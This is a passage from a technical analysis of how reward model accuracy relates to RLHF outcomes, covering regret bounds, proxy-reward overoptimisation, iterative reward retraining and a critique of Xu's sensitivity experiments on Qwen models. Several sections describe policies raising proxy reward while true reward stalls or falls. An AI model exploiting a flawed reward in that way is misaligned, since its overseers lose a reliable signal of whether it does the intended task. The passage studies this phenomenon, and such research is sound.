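During the first couple of passes, training on one of the proxies even produced a better policy than training on the ground truth. So when training is short, reducing the uniform error to zero can make the resulting policy worse. The regret bound allows for this, because regret may exceed 2e_n/(1 − γ) by as much as δ, the amount by which training falls short of the best learned return. A more accurate reward lowers e_n but can raise δ.

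This problem can remain even as the learned reward converges to the true one. On a common scale, the standard deviation of R_n over the starting model's responses differs from that of R by at most e_n. As the error vanishes, the standard deviation of R_n approaches that of R, which may be small. Longer training favours accuracy. When policies were trained on the proxies, the true reward levelled off sooner than when they were trained on the ground truth, and it sometimes fell.

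The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, whose scores on a standard accuracy benchmark ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. No single reward model, not even the most accurate, gave the best results for every starting policy. High reward variance isn't enough either. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest increases in learned reward, but not in true reward.

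How much accuracy matters depends on the method. With best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because only the ranking matters. Malik and colleagues similarly found that their benchmark's scores are a good guide for best-of-n sampling, but that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. They advise developers to use the top-ranked reward model's training recipe to build one suited to their own policy, rather than simply downloading the top-ranked model.

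### Refining the reward model with fresh data

Developers can also retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the latest policy's responses. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the policy moves a total distance d in k equal rounds, the final gold score is βd log k higher than after a single round. Using two rounds instead of one adds 0.69βd, a third round adds another 0.41βd, and a fourth adds another 0.29βd. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

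Wolf and colleagues also found diminishing gains in an experiment with four rounds, although it doesn't test the formula directly. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each round added labels for 1,000 instructions, and they ran almost every setting eight times with different random seeds.

Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds so far helped more than any other choice. It worked much better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample from every round, plausibly because the full data has better coverage. The latest comparisons train the reward model to score the current policy's responses, while the older ones cover bad responses that the policy no longer produces. If the reward model stops giving those responses low scores, the policy may return to them.

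Wolf and colleagues also found that the starting point of each round mattered. Restarting from the original instruction-trained model was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies started from other points, including the previous round's policy, often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. In practice, then, training on a better reward model may not undo the effects of training on a worse one. An exact maximiser would not have this problem, because its behaviour depends only on the current reward.

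### Small changes to the reward, large changes in behaviour

None of these experiments tests whether policies jump at ties. Xu comes closest, with runs on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles text and images. Each of the three classes of training prompts (safety, human values and general requests) had its own reward model.

Xu trained two versions on the same prompts in the same proportions, with only a slight change to the safety reward model. They performed very differently on a range of safety and values benchmarks not used in training. For a third version, Xu kept the original reward models but removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. This version also differed greatly from the first.

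These results are striking, but Xu doesn't say how much the safety model changed. The change may have been small on average but large for some responses. Xu also reports only one trained model for each condition, and acknowledges that random batches and updates cause differences between runs even when nothing else changes. Without repeats under new random seeds, we can't tell how much of the gap between the versions is due to the reward. Xu did find that two software frameworks produced comparable training curves and final performance, which gives some reassurance about the general setup but doesn't replace repeated comparisons.

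The policy could also shift greatly even if it depends continuously on the reward. Xu trained with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001. For a one-step problem, the stability bound from the previous section then allows the optimal policy to move by up to 500 times the uniform change in reward, so a change of 0.002 could replace one behaviour almost entirely with another.

The way training used the scores may have increased this sensitivity. For each prompt, the model generated eight responses, and the algorithm divided the differences between their scores by the spread within the group. If seven responses score 1 and the eighth scores 1.001, the eighth is reinforced as strongly as if it had scored 2. A tiny error that breaks a near-tie can therefore have a large effect on training. This would support Xu's broader claim that ties make policies fragile, but the fragility would come from the training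 algorithm, not the set of exact optima.

Removing 200 prompts tests something different, because it leaves the reward of every response unchanged and alters only which prompts the model is trained on. If a policy's behaviour could be set separately for each prompt, removing some prompts would not affect the optimum for the others. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one affects its responses to the rest. Berge's theorem doesn't describe this effect when applied to the set of all policies.

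Xu's runs are therefore evidence of sensitivity but only weak evidence of a discontinuity. A stronger test would use safety reward models whose largest differences from the original were, for example, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, with several policies trained on each using different seeds to measure the normal variation.

Xu cites two sets of results from other researchers, but these are further from such a test. Fu and colleagues (2025), the source of the earlier Qwen2.5-7B figures, compared four Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The scores are average percentages over five mathematics benchmarks.

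| Model | Correct answers | All instructions followed | Average share of instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.21 → 14.58 | 10.00 → 9.52 | 27.26 → 23.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.59 → 28.39 | 15.95 → 10.48 | 33.13 → 27.26 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.91 → 24.88 | 9.28 → 8.33 | 23.33 → 21.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.68 → 32.61 | 9.76 → 7.85 | 23.53 → 22.62 |

All four models became more accurate and worse at following instructions. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, since all four changed in the same direction, but some of the individual declines are less than one percentage point, and the figures Xu reproduces include no measure of variation between runs. More importantly, the comparison is between training and no further training rather than between two similar rewards, so there is no small change in reward to measure. The losses fit the earlier explanation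 that the reward was incomplete.

The length penalty that Xu takes from Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) has a known size, 0.0003 per token. Models trained with it learned to match the length requested in the prompt, and on average across four mathematics benchmarks they outperformed a baseline that cut the reasoning off at a limit. Xu interprets this as a shift to a better policy.

But this penalty is too large to act purely as a tie-breaker, and it should have a large and gradual effect on length with or without ties. The experiment therefore shows that a well-chosen extra term can control behaviour, but it doesn't show that an arbitrarily small term can do so.

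Researchers could turn the same method into a real test by repeating it with ever smaller weights. Among equally accurate lines of reasoning, an exact maximiser would choose one of the target length at any positive weight. With a KL penalty of 0.001, the optimal policy would instead change gradually as the weight shrank. At a weight of 0.0000003, if a line of reasoning missed the target by 1,000 tokens, its probability relative to an equally accurate one of the right length would be only about 26% lower than in the reference model.
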